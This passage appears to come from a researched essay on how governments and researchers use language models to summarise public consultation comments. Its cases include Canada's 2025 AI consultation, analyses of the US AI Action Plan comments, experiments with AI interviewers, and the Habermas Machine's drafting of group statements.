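An early test suggests that a model may also treat comments as votes when it recommends a policy. In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Raso (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a proposed US rule on refunding baggage fees when bags arrive late, along with the roughly 29 comments on it. Raso then asked for a final rule. Airlines had sent 14 of the comments and consumer groups four.

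The Department of Transportation's real rule requires a refund when a bag is more than 12 hours late on a domestic flight. Claude's draft allowed airlines 18 hours, counted only from when the passenger reported the bag missing. All the changes it recommended favoured the airlines. Raso repeated the test with only four comments, two from airline associations and two from consumer advocates. This time the draft matched the real rule, with a 12-hour limit counted from when the passenger could leave the plane.

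Raso concluded that the number of comments on each side may have had too much influence. That is plausible, but removing 25 comments also removed any arguments that appeared only in them. Claude's first draft, for example, cited the difficulties of ultra-low-cost airlines and of carriers with infrequent flights. A cleaner test would keep the arguments fixed and change only the number of comments, by adding ten reworded copies of one airline's comment. Raso's test also covered only one rule, and a model's answer can vary between attempts.

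Claude did better at summarizing the comments, and Raso thought its summaries could save staff time. That model is now old, but the question has become more pressing. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the same department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft rules, and that an official had told staff a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

A more recent test in *DOCKET* compared comments that models wrote on 558 real proposed rules with the comments people had sent. Only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched a point a person had made about the same proposal. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its points, compared with 30% of people's, and arguments from personal experience almost disappeared. When a model and a commenter addressed the same point, four of the five models agreed least often with labor unions.

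This experiment tested how models write comments, and a model summarizing real comments may stay much closer to them. The results still suggest checking summaries for outright opposition that has been changed into a request for revisions, and for personal experience that has been changed into a remark about procedure. They are also a strong reason not to replace a consultation with comments invented by a model.

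### Why the official trials look better

The 1.4% agreement among four models and the British tools' scores of 0.75 or more measure different things. In the British trials, the software and the reviewers used the same list of themes, so they could not disagree just by wording a theme differently. It is fairer to compare the British scores with the second stage of the American experiment, in which the models used the experts' list.

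Requiring four models to agree is also a demanding test. If each model independently picks a comment's most obvious theme 74% of the time, all four will pick it for only 30% of comments, almost exactly the rate Najera and colleagues found with the expert list. The British scores compare only two sets of labels.

Partial credit explains more of the gap. The F1 score gives credit for partly correct answers, whereas the American test allowed one theme per comment and counted anything else as wrong. By a stricter standard, the British results look less impressive and close to the best American one. Reviewers in Consult's two largest published trials left all of its labels unchanged for 60% and 73% of answers, and Gemini scored 70% on the American test.

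But the British reviewers had usually seen the software's labels, and the American test gives some idea of how much that matters. One person labelled 40 comments without help, then saw the models' labels and could revise each answer. The instructions warned against changing a label just because several models agreed, but the person changed 21 of the 40, and 12 of the new labels matched an idea that a model had already suggested.

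Some of those changes may have been improvements, but at least one probably wasn't. A trainee dietitian had written in support of the rule because many families could not afford healthy food. The reader first labeled this as improving the health of "less-affluent people", then broadened the label to the whole population after reading a quotation that a model had selected. The new label no longer singled out the families the comment was about. The experiment shows that a careful reader can change a sound label after seeing a model's work. It can't show how often this happens, since it had one reader and 40 comments, half of them chosen because the models' outputs differed sharply.

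The material differed too. The British answers were mostly short replies to set questions, whereas the American comments addressed a whole rule and some were long attached letters. The deliberation and parliamentary experiments scored finished prose and didn't test sorting, so they are better evidence about a model's draft summary than about the counts in a table of themes.

The results an official should rely on therefore depend on the consultation. When people give short answers to set questions and officials have approved a list of themes, the transport department's blind score of 0.75 is probably the best guide. The American experiment is the closer match for an open request for information about AI, and in that case it is sensible to have two or three different models propose themes before anyone settles on a list.

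## AI policy consultations read by language models in Canada and the United States

In 2025, Canada and the United States each asked the public what national AI policy should be, and each received more than 10,000 replies. Canada's innovation department, ISED, used language models to sort its replies and draft part of its summary. The US government published the comments, and outside groups analysed them with their own software. Nobody has published a blind evaluation of the results in either country, so most of the evidence comes from comparing the summaries with the comments and with the policies that followed.

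### How Canada sorted 64,600 answers

The online consultation ran throughout October 2025 and was the largest in ISED's history. More than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six answers each. The questions fell under eight headings, from research and talent to security. Separately, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, appointed a task force of 28 experts, who submitted 32 reports.

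ISED published its findings in February 2026 in English and in French, the latter as *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d’IA* (2026). The department first used SimpleSurvey, a tool that analyses keywords, topics and sentiment. It then built a pipeline with Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and staff reviewed the work at several stages. ISED analysed the experts' reports in the same way.

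ISED used models from four companies but doesn't explain whether they voted, split the answers between them or did different jobs. Using models from different companies could make a majority vote more reliable. In *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost asked why the department needed four models and pointed out that it had not disclosed its prompts, its criteria for sorting answers or its method of checking them.

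The only published measure of quality is a success rate of "at least 90%" in sorting answers into "specific intents". This could mean that reviewers agreed with 90% of the labels, or that the pipeline found a label for 90% of the answers and left the rest unsorted. The French wording is just as ambiguous. ISED doesn't say how many answers the reviewers checked or whether they saw the models' labels first, which the British trials suggest could make a large difference. Even if 90% of the answers had the right label, about 6,500 would have a wrong one, enough to outnumber the real examples of a rare theme such as the request to exempt small firms.

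ISED discloses that staff also paraphrased some of the pipeline's output in the report and copied some directly, but it doesn't identify the copied passages. The English edition prints this disclosure twice in a row with slightly different wording, which suggests nobody proofread the page closely.

The report gives no counts for any theme, so readers can't tell whether one of its listed proposals, a sovereign wealth fund with a venture capital arm, came from three people or 3,000. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, defended this kind of report in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, an article by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. She said it is meant to give "a flavour" of the discussion.

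That defence is fair for a report written from meeting notes, but ISED's pipeline had already sorted the answers by theme, so a table of counts would have taken little extra work. A warning above the table could have kept readers from treating the counts as votes.

ISED also received close to 300 papers and letters that didn't follow its questions, from private individuals, academics, businesses, and government and non-government organizations. The report summarizes only the submissions from businesses and organizations, and doesn't explain why it leaves out those from individuals and academics.

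### Who replied

About 83% of participants replied as individuals and 17% for an organization. Where they lived is much less certain. Quebec has about 22% of Canada's population but only 7.6% of the participants who gave a location. British Columbia has about 14% of the population and 20.6% of those participants. People aged 65 and over make up nearly a fifth of Canadians but only 5% of those who answered the question about age.

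These percentages cover only the 3,132 participants (28%) who gave a location, so the Quebec figure represents about 240 people. The shares ISED published, including the roughly 2% from outside Canada, add up to about 87%, and the report doesn't account for the rest. Counting only people who named a province or territory raises Quebec's share to about 9%, still less than half its share of the population. For Quebec to have been fully represented among all participants, about 27% of those who gave no location would have had to live there. That is possible, but it would mean that Quebecers were far less willing than other Canadians to give their location.

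ISED's results page makes the participants look more specialized than they probably were. It lists information technology and cybersecurity first among sectors, at 35%. That is 645 of the 1,860 people who named their organization's sector, or under 6% of all participants. The 1,860 are about 16% of participants, close to the 17% who replied for an organization, so the sector figures probably describe mainly organizations.

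Scassa reported that civil society groups that had signed an open letter against the process planned to boycott it. Better sorting of the responses could not recover the views of critics who stayed away. A spokesperson for the minister told BetaKit that the government was continuing to strengthen its engagement with underrepresented groups and regions.

Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, a Bloc Québécois member of parliament, moved that ISED hand over the names of everyone who had replied. Global News reported that a decision on the motion was deferred. The names could help people look for duplicate replies, but handing them over might also discourage people from criticizing their employer or the government in future consultations. ISED had removed names from the published answers, but Attard-Frost warned that they still included personal stories and descriptions of jobs and employers that could identify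 people. Attard-Frost also warned that participants could not opt out of having language models process their answers.

### Did the summary hide disagreement?

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist compared the experts' 32 reports with ISED's summary of them. He uploaded the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked each for the main themes and areas of disagreement. He concluded that the reports were much blunter than the summary. The experts thought Canada was good at AI research but bad at turning it into products and large companies, and several blamed slow government decisions.

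The experts also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Some thought that grants had shielded companies from competition and that the government would help them more by buying from them. ISED's summary of the same reports recommends grants and better government purchasing in a single paragraph, without indicating that some experts preferred purchasing to grants.

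An obvious weakness of Geist's method is that a chatbot asked to find disagreements may exaggerate or invent them. ISED says it used its models to find "common themes", so the different instructions might explain part of the gap between the results without anyone having tried to hide anything. The summary would still mislead readers, because a model searching for common themes can easily report a dispute as a shared interest in the same subject.

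People who read the reports themselves came to a similar view. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* describes a "fractured but urgent" road map. BetaKit also reported that Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser at the department, looked through some of the reports and found that the experts often agreed on the problems but not on the solutions. The 32 reports total nearly 350 pages, which one official could read in a few days, so the case for using a model was much weaker here than for the 64,600 public answers.

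The summary of the public's answers also becomes milder towards the end. In the main text, respondents demand "strict regulation" of generative AI and penalties for companies that break the rules. Scassa noticed that the conclusion instead refers to "regulatory clarity" and a general consensus on certification, audits and AI literacy. She called this a convenient consensus around where the government was probably heading anyway. She slightly overstates the change, since the conclusion keeps a call for strict liability laws, but it leaves out the scepticism about generative AI that the main text describes as strong and common.

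All of this can happen even when the model works properly. Scassa points out that people regularly slant summaries, but that describing a technical process can make the result seem more objective than it is. ISED went further and called its reporting "unbiased".

The department defends the pipeline by reporting that it saved months, that reviewers validated and refined the models' work, and that the project followed federal guidance on responsible use of AI. It also cites advice from Canadian research experts, who commented on the method and suggested using the task force's reports to help find important minority opinions among the public's answers. The reports might have helped identify a technical argument that experts had also made, but they would have been less useful for finding a worry that no expert on the task force shared.

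ISED deserves the most credit for publishing the raw answers, which it released on 2 February 2026 according to its catalogue entry (ISED, 2026). Scassa thinks this should become standard practice because critics could check the summary immediately instead of requesting the data and waiting. She also suspects that officials have already used generative AI on other consultations without disclosing it. If so, ISED attracted more criticism partly because it was more open.

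### Counting words in the answers

BetaKit used the published answers to estimate what ISED had left out. Its journalists listed keywords for four themes (economic growth, productivity, ethical harms and environmental harms) and used a short program to count how often they appeared. Keywords for economic benefits and keywords for harms appeared almost equally often, and BetaKit concluded that the public was divided.

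The article gives two sets of figures without explaining the difference:

| Theme | Near the start of the article | Later in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth or benefits | 35.6% of entries | 35% of entries |
| AI harms or ethical harms | 34.6% of entries | 32% of entries |
| Environmental harms | Not given | 27% of responses |
| Productivity | Not given | 21% of entries |

The gap between benefits and harms is either one percentage point or three. Both are small compared with the uncertainty in the method.

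Seven of the ten most common word families that BetaKit lists from the answers (ethics, sector, industry, investment, risk, environment and talent) also appear in ISED's English questions. For example, ISED asked how Canadian research could remain "globally competitive and ethically grounded", and what Canada could learn from countries that are good at "investment attraction". "Environment" appears in the questions only in the phrase "business enabling environment", and does not refer to the natural environment. Anyone who repeated a question before answering it would have added to BetaKit's counts.

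Keywords also can't show which side a person is on. For example, "Ethics rules are strangling start-ups" would count towards ethical harms, and "growth isn't worth the damage" would count towards economic growth. The example keywords that BetaKit published are all in English, and a list without French words would miss most answers in French.

BetaKit found over 89,000 mentions of economic growth in 35% of entries, but it isn't clear whether an "entry" is one answer or everything one person wrote. Entries that mention growth would average about four mentions each in the first case and more than 22 in the second. The first seems more likely, but then 35% of entries doesn't mean 35% of people. For example, a person who answered six questions and mentioned growth in two of them would count as six entries, two of which mention growth.

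Equal percentages also don't show that the public is divided. If everyone welcomed economic growth and everyone worried about privacy, the two themes would be equally common even though nobody disagreed. The translator who wants labels but fears the cost of audits would likewise be counted under two themes.

ISED's report follows the order of the questions, so a subject's position isn't evidence of how ISED ranked it. BetaKit also suggests that the report made productivity look more important than it was, but bases this on adoption of AI by industry and government being the second subject.

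But the questions favoured economic subjects. Ten of the 26 were about adopting AI, turning research into products or building large Canadian companies, and only three were about safe AI and public trust. Participants still mentioned harms almost as often as growth, which suggests that they cared about harms more than the choice of questions reflected. The raw answers make a better count possible. It would take one question at a time, ignore the words in the question, and report how many people raised each theme. Somebody would also have to read a sample of the answers to see what people meant.

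BetaKit asked the minister's office for more detail on how the department had weighted the answers. A spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data but didn't comment on the weighting.

### A rival consultation

More than 160 organizations and experts signed the open letter of October 2025. They objected to the 30-day deadline, a task force skewed towards industry, and survey questions that put economic benefits first, according to *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), an announcement by ICLMG, a Canadian civil liberties coalition. The coalition also complained that AI, rather than public officials, was assessing the responses.

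Critics of the process launched the People's Consultation on AI on 21 January 2026 and kept it open for nearly eight weeks. They published background material and a guide for groups that wanted to discuss AI locally and write a submission together. The consultation drew 65 submissions, which went to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory human rights assessments of public-sector AI. Another group proposed taxing corporations that benefit from adopting AI, and several submissions raised the issue of job losses.

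One submission could represent a whole evening's discussion, so comparing 65 submissions with 11,300 participants would be unfair. An official could also read all 65 without software. But the organizers openly criticized the government's approach, so their consultation probably drew even more heavily on people who shared their concerns.

### What Canada's strategy did with the answers

The government released its AI strategy in June 2026. In his opening message in ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon cites the more than 11,000 submissions and says the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". He also calls it the "pragmatic and prudent approach" that Canadians had asked for.

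Many of the strategy's commitments match requests in ISED's summary, including free AI literacy training, a new supercomputer, support for Canadian companies through government purchasing, and modern privacy and online safety laws. But this is weak evidence that the consultation changed anything. When ISED published the summary, BetaKit observed that its main points matched much of what Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney had already advocated, so the strategy might have looked much the same if nobody had replied.

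It would be more telling if the government had adopted requests it had not already favoured, but it did little or nothing about some of the clearest demands in the summary. Creators had asked for stronger intellectual property laws, consent before companies use their work, and fair payment. Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’* reported that the word "copyright" does not appear in the 50-page strategy, although the minister had promised to address the subject.

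Respondents had also called for strict rules and penalties. In *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), a collection of reactions in the Canadian magazine The Walrus, Attard-Frost described the strategy's framework for regulating AI as largely voluntary. Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, noted that the term "human rights" never appears in the strategy.

The plan for adoption only partly fits the summary, in which ISED reported widespread concern about premature deployment and a wish for a cautious, evidence-based approach. ISED's strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. A government can have good reasons to reject what respondents want, especially when they are unrepresentative, as these probably were. But the summary contains no counts, so it doesn't show whether the strategy went against most respondents or only a few.

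For public opinion as a whole, the strategy cites evidence from outside the consultation, reporting that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful and half regard it as a threat to humanity. It treats low trust and low literacy as obstacles to adoption. Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher at York University, objected in The Walrus that this treats dissent as something to cure, when the government should be trying to understand it. The consultation's free-text answers could have helped with this, because they may explain why people distrust AI, which percentages cannot do.

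### The US AI Action Plan

The White House published the 10,068 comments on its AI Action Plan in April 2025 and the plan itself in July. There seems to be no public account of how officials read the comments, whether by hand or with software. In its announcement, the White House named the kinds of people and organizations it had asked and praised the volume of replies. NITRD, the office that posted the comments, worked to remove proprietary information first, so a person or program must have gone through the text, but this doesn't show that anyone weighed the arguments.

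The comments were public, so outside groups could analyze them too. Within about a week, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had used AI to extract recommendations from the comments and build a searchable database. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313 submissions, or about 93%, came from individuals. About 40% of these were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. Around 95% concerned AI and copyright, often its effect on artists.

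IFP described over 90% of the individuals' submissions as extremely short, negative and "non-substantive", and focused on 721 submissions from organizations. It counted 4,784 recommendations in these and grouped them into 20 topics. The most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property.

Whether it was right to set individuals' submissions aside depends on the purpose. A list of arguments needs only one entry for the demand that AI companies get artists' permission, however many people make it. But a one-line demand is still a view on policy, and a summary of who holds which view would have to start with it. If IFP's figures are right, about 8,800 individuals wrote about copyright, and they account for 88% of all submissions. When individuals are excluded, the submissions are mostly about regulation and infrastructure.

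Counting recommendations also gives more weight to organizations that can afford to write long submissions. The 721 submissions contained between six and seven recommendations each on average, but a technology company with a policy department could make 30 and a small charity only one. IFP gives no error rate for its extraction, and its own interests shaped the write-up. It describes recommendations in detail only for popular topics that overlap with its work, such as export controls and energy for data centres. It gives no such description for two of the three most popular topics, "standards and regulation" and "data and intellectual property".

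The database has a practical advantage over an ordinary summary because IFP recorded which part of the government each recommendation was meant for, if the writer named one. About 12% were for the Department of Commerce, and an official there could start with those. IFP also compared organizations by type and found that leading AI developers tended to write about infrastructure and deregulation while avoiding ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks, a pattern that a single list of popular topics would not have shown.

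### Comparing the comments with the plan

IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, compared the final plan with the comments from 755 organizations. The plan included common requests for training in AI skills, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. It left out other common requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The plan also gave a high priority to "woke AI", a subject that only a few organizations had raised.

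The plan's omissions are more interesting than its support for data centres, which the administration already wanted before it asked for comments. According to IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright, as were numerous organizations. The plan doesn't give a position on copyright, but President Trump did in his speech announcing it, arguing that enforcement shouldn't go so far that it holds back innovation.

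IAPP doesn't explain how it identified common requests, and it uses phrases such as "countless calls" instead of numbers. Its comparison is still easier to check than ISED's summary because readers can search the plan for the three missing subjects.

For *The People Have Spoken*, Harvard researchers Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka read submissions closely and also analysed them with language software. The submissions it describes came from organizations, including large technology companies, investors, universities and civil society groups. The researchers looked for agreement and disagreement between groups and matched the groups to a set of general outlooks on AI that they had defined earlier. Companies broadly supported American leadership and light regulation.

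### An earlier analysis of individuals' comments

Imbue, the AI company that asked 15 yes-or-no questions about each comment on AI accountability in 2023, analysed only the roughly 1,200 comments from individuals, nearly the opposite of what IFP did. *The need for trust* explores how a government agency could use a language model to learn from these comments, which were overwhelmingly negative. People worried far more about losing their jobs and about copyright than about discrimination or AI systems that nobody can control. Imbue found it curious that these priorities contrasted with those of many AI experts.

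| Analysis | Comments it concentrated on | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | 721 from organizations | AI extracted recommendations and sorted them by topic | Regulation, infrastructure and intellectual property were the most popular topics |
| IAPP | 755 from organizations | Comparison with the final plan | The plan omitted copyright, privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses |
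| Carvão and colleagues | Submissions from organizations | Close reading and language software | Companies favoured American leadership and light regulation |
| Imbue | About 1,200 from individuals, on AI accountability | A model answered set questions about each comment | Jobs and copyright were the main worries |

Imbue could count only the worries that its questions covered, and its early models made mistakes. But two years later, a different group using newer software also found that copyright was prominent among the individuals who commented on the Action Plan, so Imbue's method is unlikely to be the only reason copyright stood out.

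The prominence of copyright may still reflect who comments more than what Americans think. Artists and writers have a direct stake in it and are good at writing and reaching an audience.

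## Trials of language models that help people give their views

Artists and writers can object to an AI policy without help, but many other people either give up when they open the consultation document or send two lines that leave out what they know. Researchers have tried using language models to help people draft comments, to interview them, and to help small groups agree on a statement. Hardly any of these trials took place inside a real government consultation, so they show more about how people use these tools than about what officials would receive.

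### Help with drafting

*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) reports that research on US rulemaking has found a large gap between comments from individuals and those from organized, well-resourced groups. Individuals tend to send mass comments with little context or new information.

In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) ran two tests of whether a language model narrows this gap. In the first, people wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a model's help and some alone. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, but they did not report understanding the policy any better. Education remained the strongest predictor of understanding, according to the researchers' summary of the work. In the second test, reviewers gave higher ratings to the comments written with help, whatever the writer's education.

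No educational group gained more than the others, so the gap between them did not shrink. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the help could still matter most to less-educated people, because it may make their comments good enough for officials to take seriously. That is plausible if officials have such a standard and don't raise it once everyone's comments improve. Education is also only a rough stand-in for resources. A trade association has lawyers, data and staff who follow the rule for years, which a drafting tool doesn't provide.

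Evidence from real use is less encouraging. In 2023, the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. People in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access ten weeks before Australians did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) estimated the tool's effects by comparing trends in those three countries with trends in Australia. The tool added about 55 words to the median petition, previously 110 words long, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. People who rated a sample of petitions found those from the period with the tool better written and more persuasive.

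But the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by almost five percentage points, and the tool did not bring more people to the site. Signatures come from the public, so the fall is weak evidence about how officials would react to a polished comment. The lack of new writers is more relevant, because better-written comments from the same people do not make a consultation more representative.

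The petitions also became more alike, by about 9% on a measure of similarity in meaning. If people independently used the same tool to write comments for a consultation, software that groups similar comments could wrongly label them as members of a campaign.

Drafting help might also change what people say they want. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a model suggested messages during heated political chats, and people could accept, edit or ignore them. The suggestions did not shift people's policy positions. But a tool that writes a whole comment from one line has more room to add opinions the person did not express.

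### How a chatbot chooses its next question

The translator's comment would be more useful to an official if it gave the price of an audit. An interviewer can ask for that figure, which a drafting tool can't supply on its own.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, built an interviewer with three parts, all running on the same small model. One part checks whether the person has already answered the next main question, so the interviewer can skip it. Another rewords the question to fit what the person has said, and the third writes follow-up questions. The researchers wrote all the main questions. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), the interviewer had a goal for each opening question, such as learning what the person does for a living, and kept asking until time ran out or three exchanges had passed.

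Such limits are necessary because models tend to keep asking follow-up questions. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,800 Americans in which a chatbot could ask one follow-up per question. The chatbot asked one after at least 96% of answers. Most follow-ups asked for more detail, and the rest tried to bring the answer back to the question.

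In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) planned to use GPT-4o to interview Germans about migration. When they tried the newer GPT-5 with the same instructions, it went off topic and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. An agency that changes models halfway through a consultation could therefore end up with two sets of answers that it can't fairly compare.

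### What the interviews add

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to discuss asking for help with their studies in a text chat with either the AI interviewer or a trained but non-expert person. The AI asked 31 questions on average and the people asked 14, largely because the AI took three seconds to respond and the people took 39. Students wrote 65% more text in total for the AI. Their individual answers to it were shorter, at 112 characters compared with 150, but this difference could be due to chance.

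Two coders rated the specificity of the answers on a five-point scale. Answers given to the AI interviewer averaged 3.6, and those given to human interviewers averaged 3.8. With so few students, the experiment can't rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points, which would be large. The AI interviewer also malfunctioned on the first day, and the researchers discarded all four of its interviews from that day.

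In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, follow-ups made people's answers to opinion questions more specific and drew out more reasons. However, the words people added were no more distinct from other people's than the words in their first answers, so the group as a whole may not have raised many new points. Counting words is a crude test of this, since "a month's income" is made of ordinary words but could still tell an official something new.

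Interviews can also explain why people hold a position, which a rating scale does not record. Wuttke and colleagues asked supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, to place themselves on an 11-point scale from easing immigration to restricting it, and the two groups gave fairly similar answers. In the interviews, however, social cohesion accounted for 19% of what SPD supporters said and 9% of what FDP supporters said.

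### Who takes part, and who gives up

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the largest set of interviews about AI itself. In December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of it, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The company had first tested the interviewer on 1,250 professionals. The interviewer asked fixed questions about people's hopes and fears and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Unreliable output was the most common worry, at 27%, followed by jobs and the economy, at 22%.

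All of these people already used Claude, and a separate poll suggests how much that matters. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026) and weighted the results to match the population. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. But people who used AI daily both at work and at home supported a government role in AI about as often as everyone else, at 74% against 71%. Interviewing only users would therefore distort a consultation on AI and jobs more than one on whether to regulate AI at all. (The 22% and the poll's overall figure of 64% are not comparable, because the poll showed people a list of harms.)

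Follow-up questions may also have shaped the results. Many people began by talking about productivity and moved on to family or free time when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. The question may have helped them say what they really wanted, but it also encouraged loftier answers. Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes before fears may also have biased the responses.

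Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to a voice interview, a text chat or a choice of the two, but could analyse only 571. They lost about a quarter because they could not match the interviews to the survey records, a fault that better software would fix. Many others quit, mostly people assigned to voice. Those who finished generally rated the interview at least as highly as an ordinary survey, but many would prefer the survey next time, especially those who had used the text chat. Spoken interviews produced twice as many words as text chats, and typed answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. It is probably best to offer both and keep the text version short.

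In the American experiment, follow-ups asking for detail or relevance raised drop-out by only two to three percentage points on the first question and had no clear effect on drop-out on later questions. They doubled the length of the survey from three minutes to six.

Researchers know much less about whether people answer an AI interviewer honestly. People may tell a machine things that they would hide from an official, or they may take less care over the truth. Most studies have measured comfort instead. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), some people felt more at ease with an AI interviewer than with a person, but only 24 people answered one of the follow-up surveys about it. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) had no human interviewers for comparison. A proper test would ask about something the researchers could check, such as whether a firm had ever paid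 for an audit.

In Guven and colleagues' experiment, five of the 20 students interviewed by AI skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by people did. The five may have been bored, or they may have felt free to refuse. The students sat in a room on campus, partly to keep them from having a chatbot write their answers, a precaution that an agency interviewing people online can't take.

### Asking people to approve their own summary

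A chatbot interviewer can show people its interpretation of their answer and ask whether it is right. This seems like an ideal check, since people know best what they meant. In one part of the American experiment, the chatbot assigned each answer to a category and asked the person to confirm it.

People agreed too readily with the categories the chatbot gave their answers. They confirmed about 95% of them, averaged over five questions, while independent coders agreed with about 75% in samples of 100 answers. Coders misreading answers could explain some of that gap, but people also chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, and coders chose it for 10% to 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey suggests.

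Suppose a chatbot tells the translator, "You support labels and are worried about the cost of audits. Is that right?" This summary is accurate but omits the translator's request for an exemption. The translator will probably say yes anyway, and so appear to approve the omission. Asking "What have I left out?" would be a better check, because agreeing would no longer be the easiest answer. When people did reject a category, they often picked a closely related one, so serious misreadings seem to have been uncommon.

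In the interview, people also approve only their own answers. Beth Simone Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that people should be able to contest a summary that represents them. They could do that only after seeing the final text, in which the government has combined their answers with thousands of others.

### How a model drafts a statement for a group

The best-known experiment in group deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It tries to write a statement that people who disagree can all accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

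1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates. Software combines the predicted rankings as in an election and picks the best few.
4. The participants rank those statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
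5. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements. The participants rank these, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

In an invented example of the election in step 3, five people discuss the bill on AI labels and audits, and the model drafts three statements. Statement A supports labels and audits for every firm, B exempts small firms from audits, and C rejects the whole bill.

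| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who want strict rules | A | B | C |
| Two who oppose the bill | C | B | A |
| The translator | B | A | C |

Only the translator likes B best. But three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine can use, always picks a statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. Rankings also limit the benefit of exaggeration. If people instead scored the statements and the software added up the scores, someone could gain influence by giving extreme scores.

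*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before it. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them, but the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. This makes the revised statements misleading as claims about what the group thinks, though it does no harm if they are used only to list arguments.

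*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the participants as a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) says more precisely that only one part of the study, a virtual citizens' assembly, had a representative sample. Its members met in groups of four or five for three weekly one-hour sessions and spent about 15 minutes on each question. They heard no experts and did no fact-finding, which take up much of a real assembly. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can help a handful of people agree on wording, but they do little to show that it can run a consultation of thousands.

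Critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a 2025 argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus, and that optimizing for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views. Statement B would be a fair compromise, but an official who read only B would not learn that two of the five people rejected the bill. A government that uses this method should also publish the losing statements and the votes.

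### Public input on how AI should behave

AI companies ran some of the first such exercises about AI itself. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, concluded that the teams shared many unspoken assumptions, and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

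In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then trained a model on the result. The participants used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. Nobody had to agree on a shared text, but voting on short statements reveals little about people's reasons. Connor (2026) argues that Polis, too, promotes a particular vision of consensus.

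Newer projects try to save participants time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with a fast mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. No government seems to have published a trial in which a model drafted group statements on AI policy, so officials who want to try this can draw only on experiments on other subjects.

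### Guaranteeing a statement to a minority

One way to avoid a false consensus is to publish several statements, but choosing them is difficult. Suppose 100 people discuss the AI bill and the organizer will publish five statements. Sixty people want labels and audits for everyone, 20 oppose the bill, and 20 own small firms and want an exemption. If the organizer picks the five most popular statements, all five could be versions of what the 60 want.

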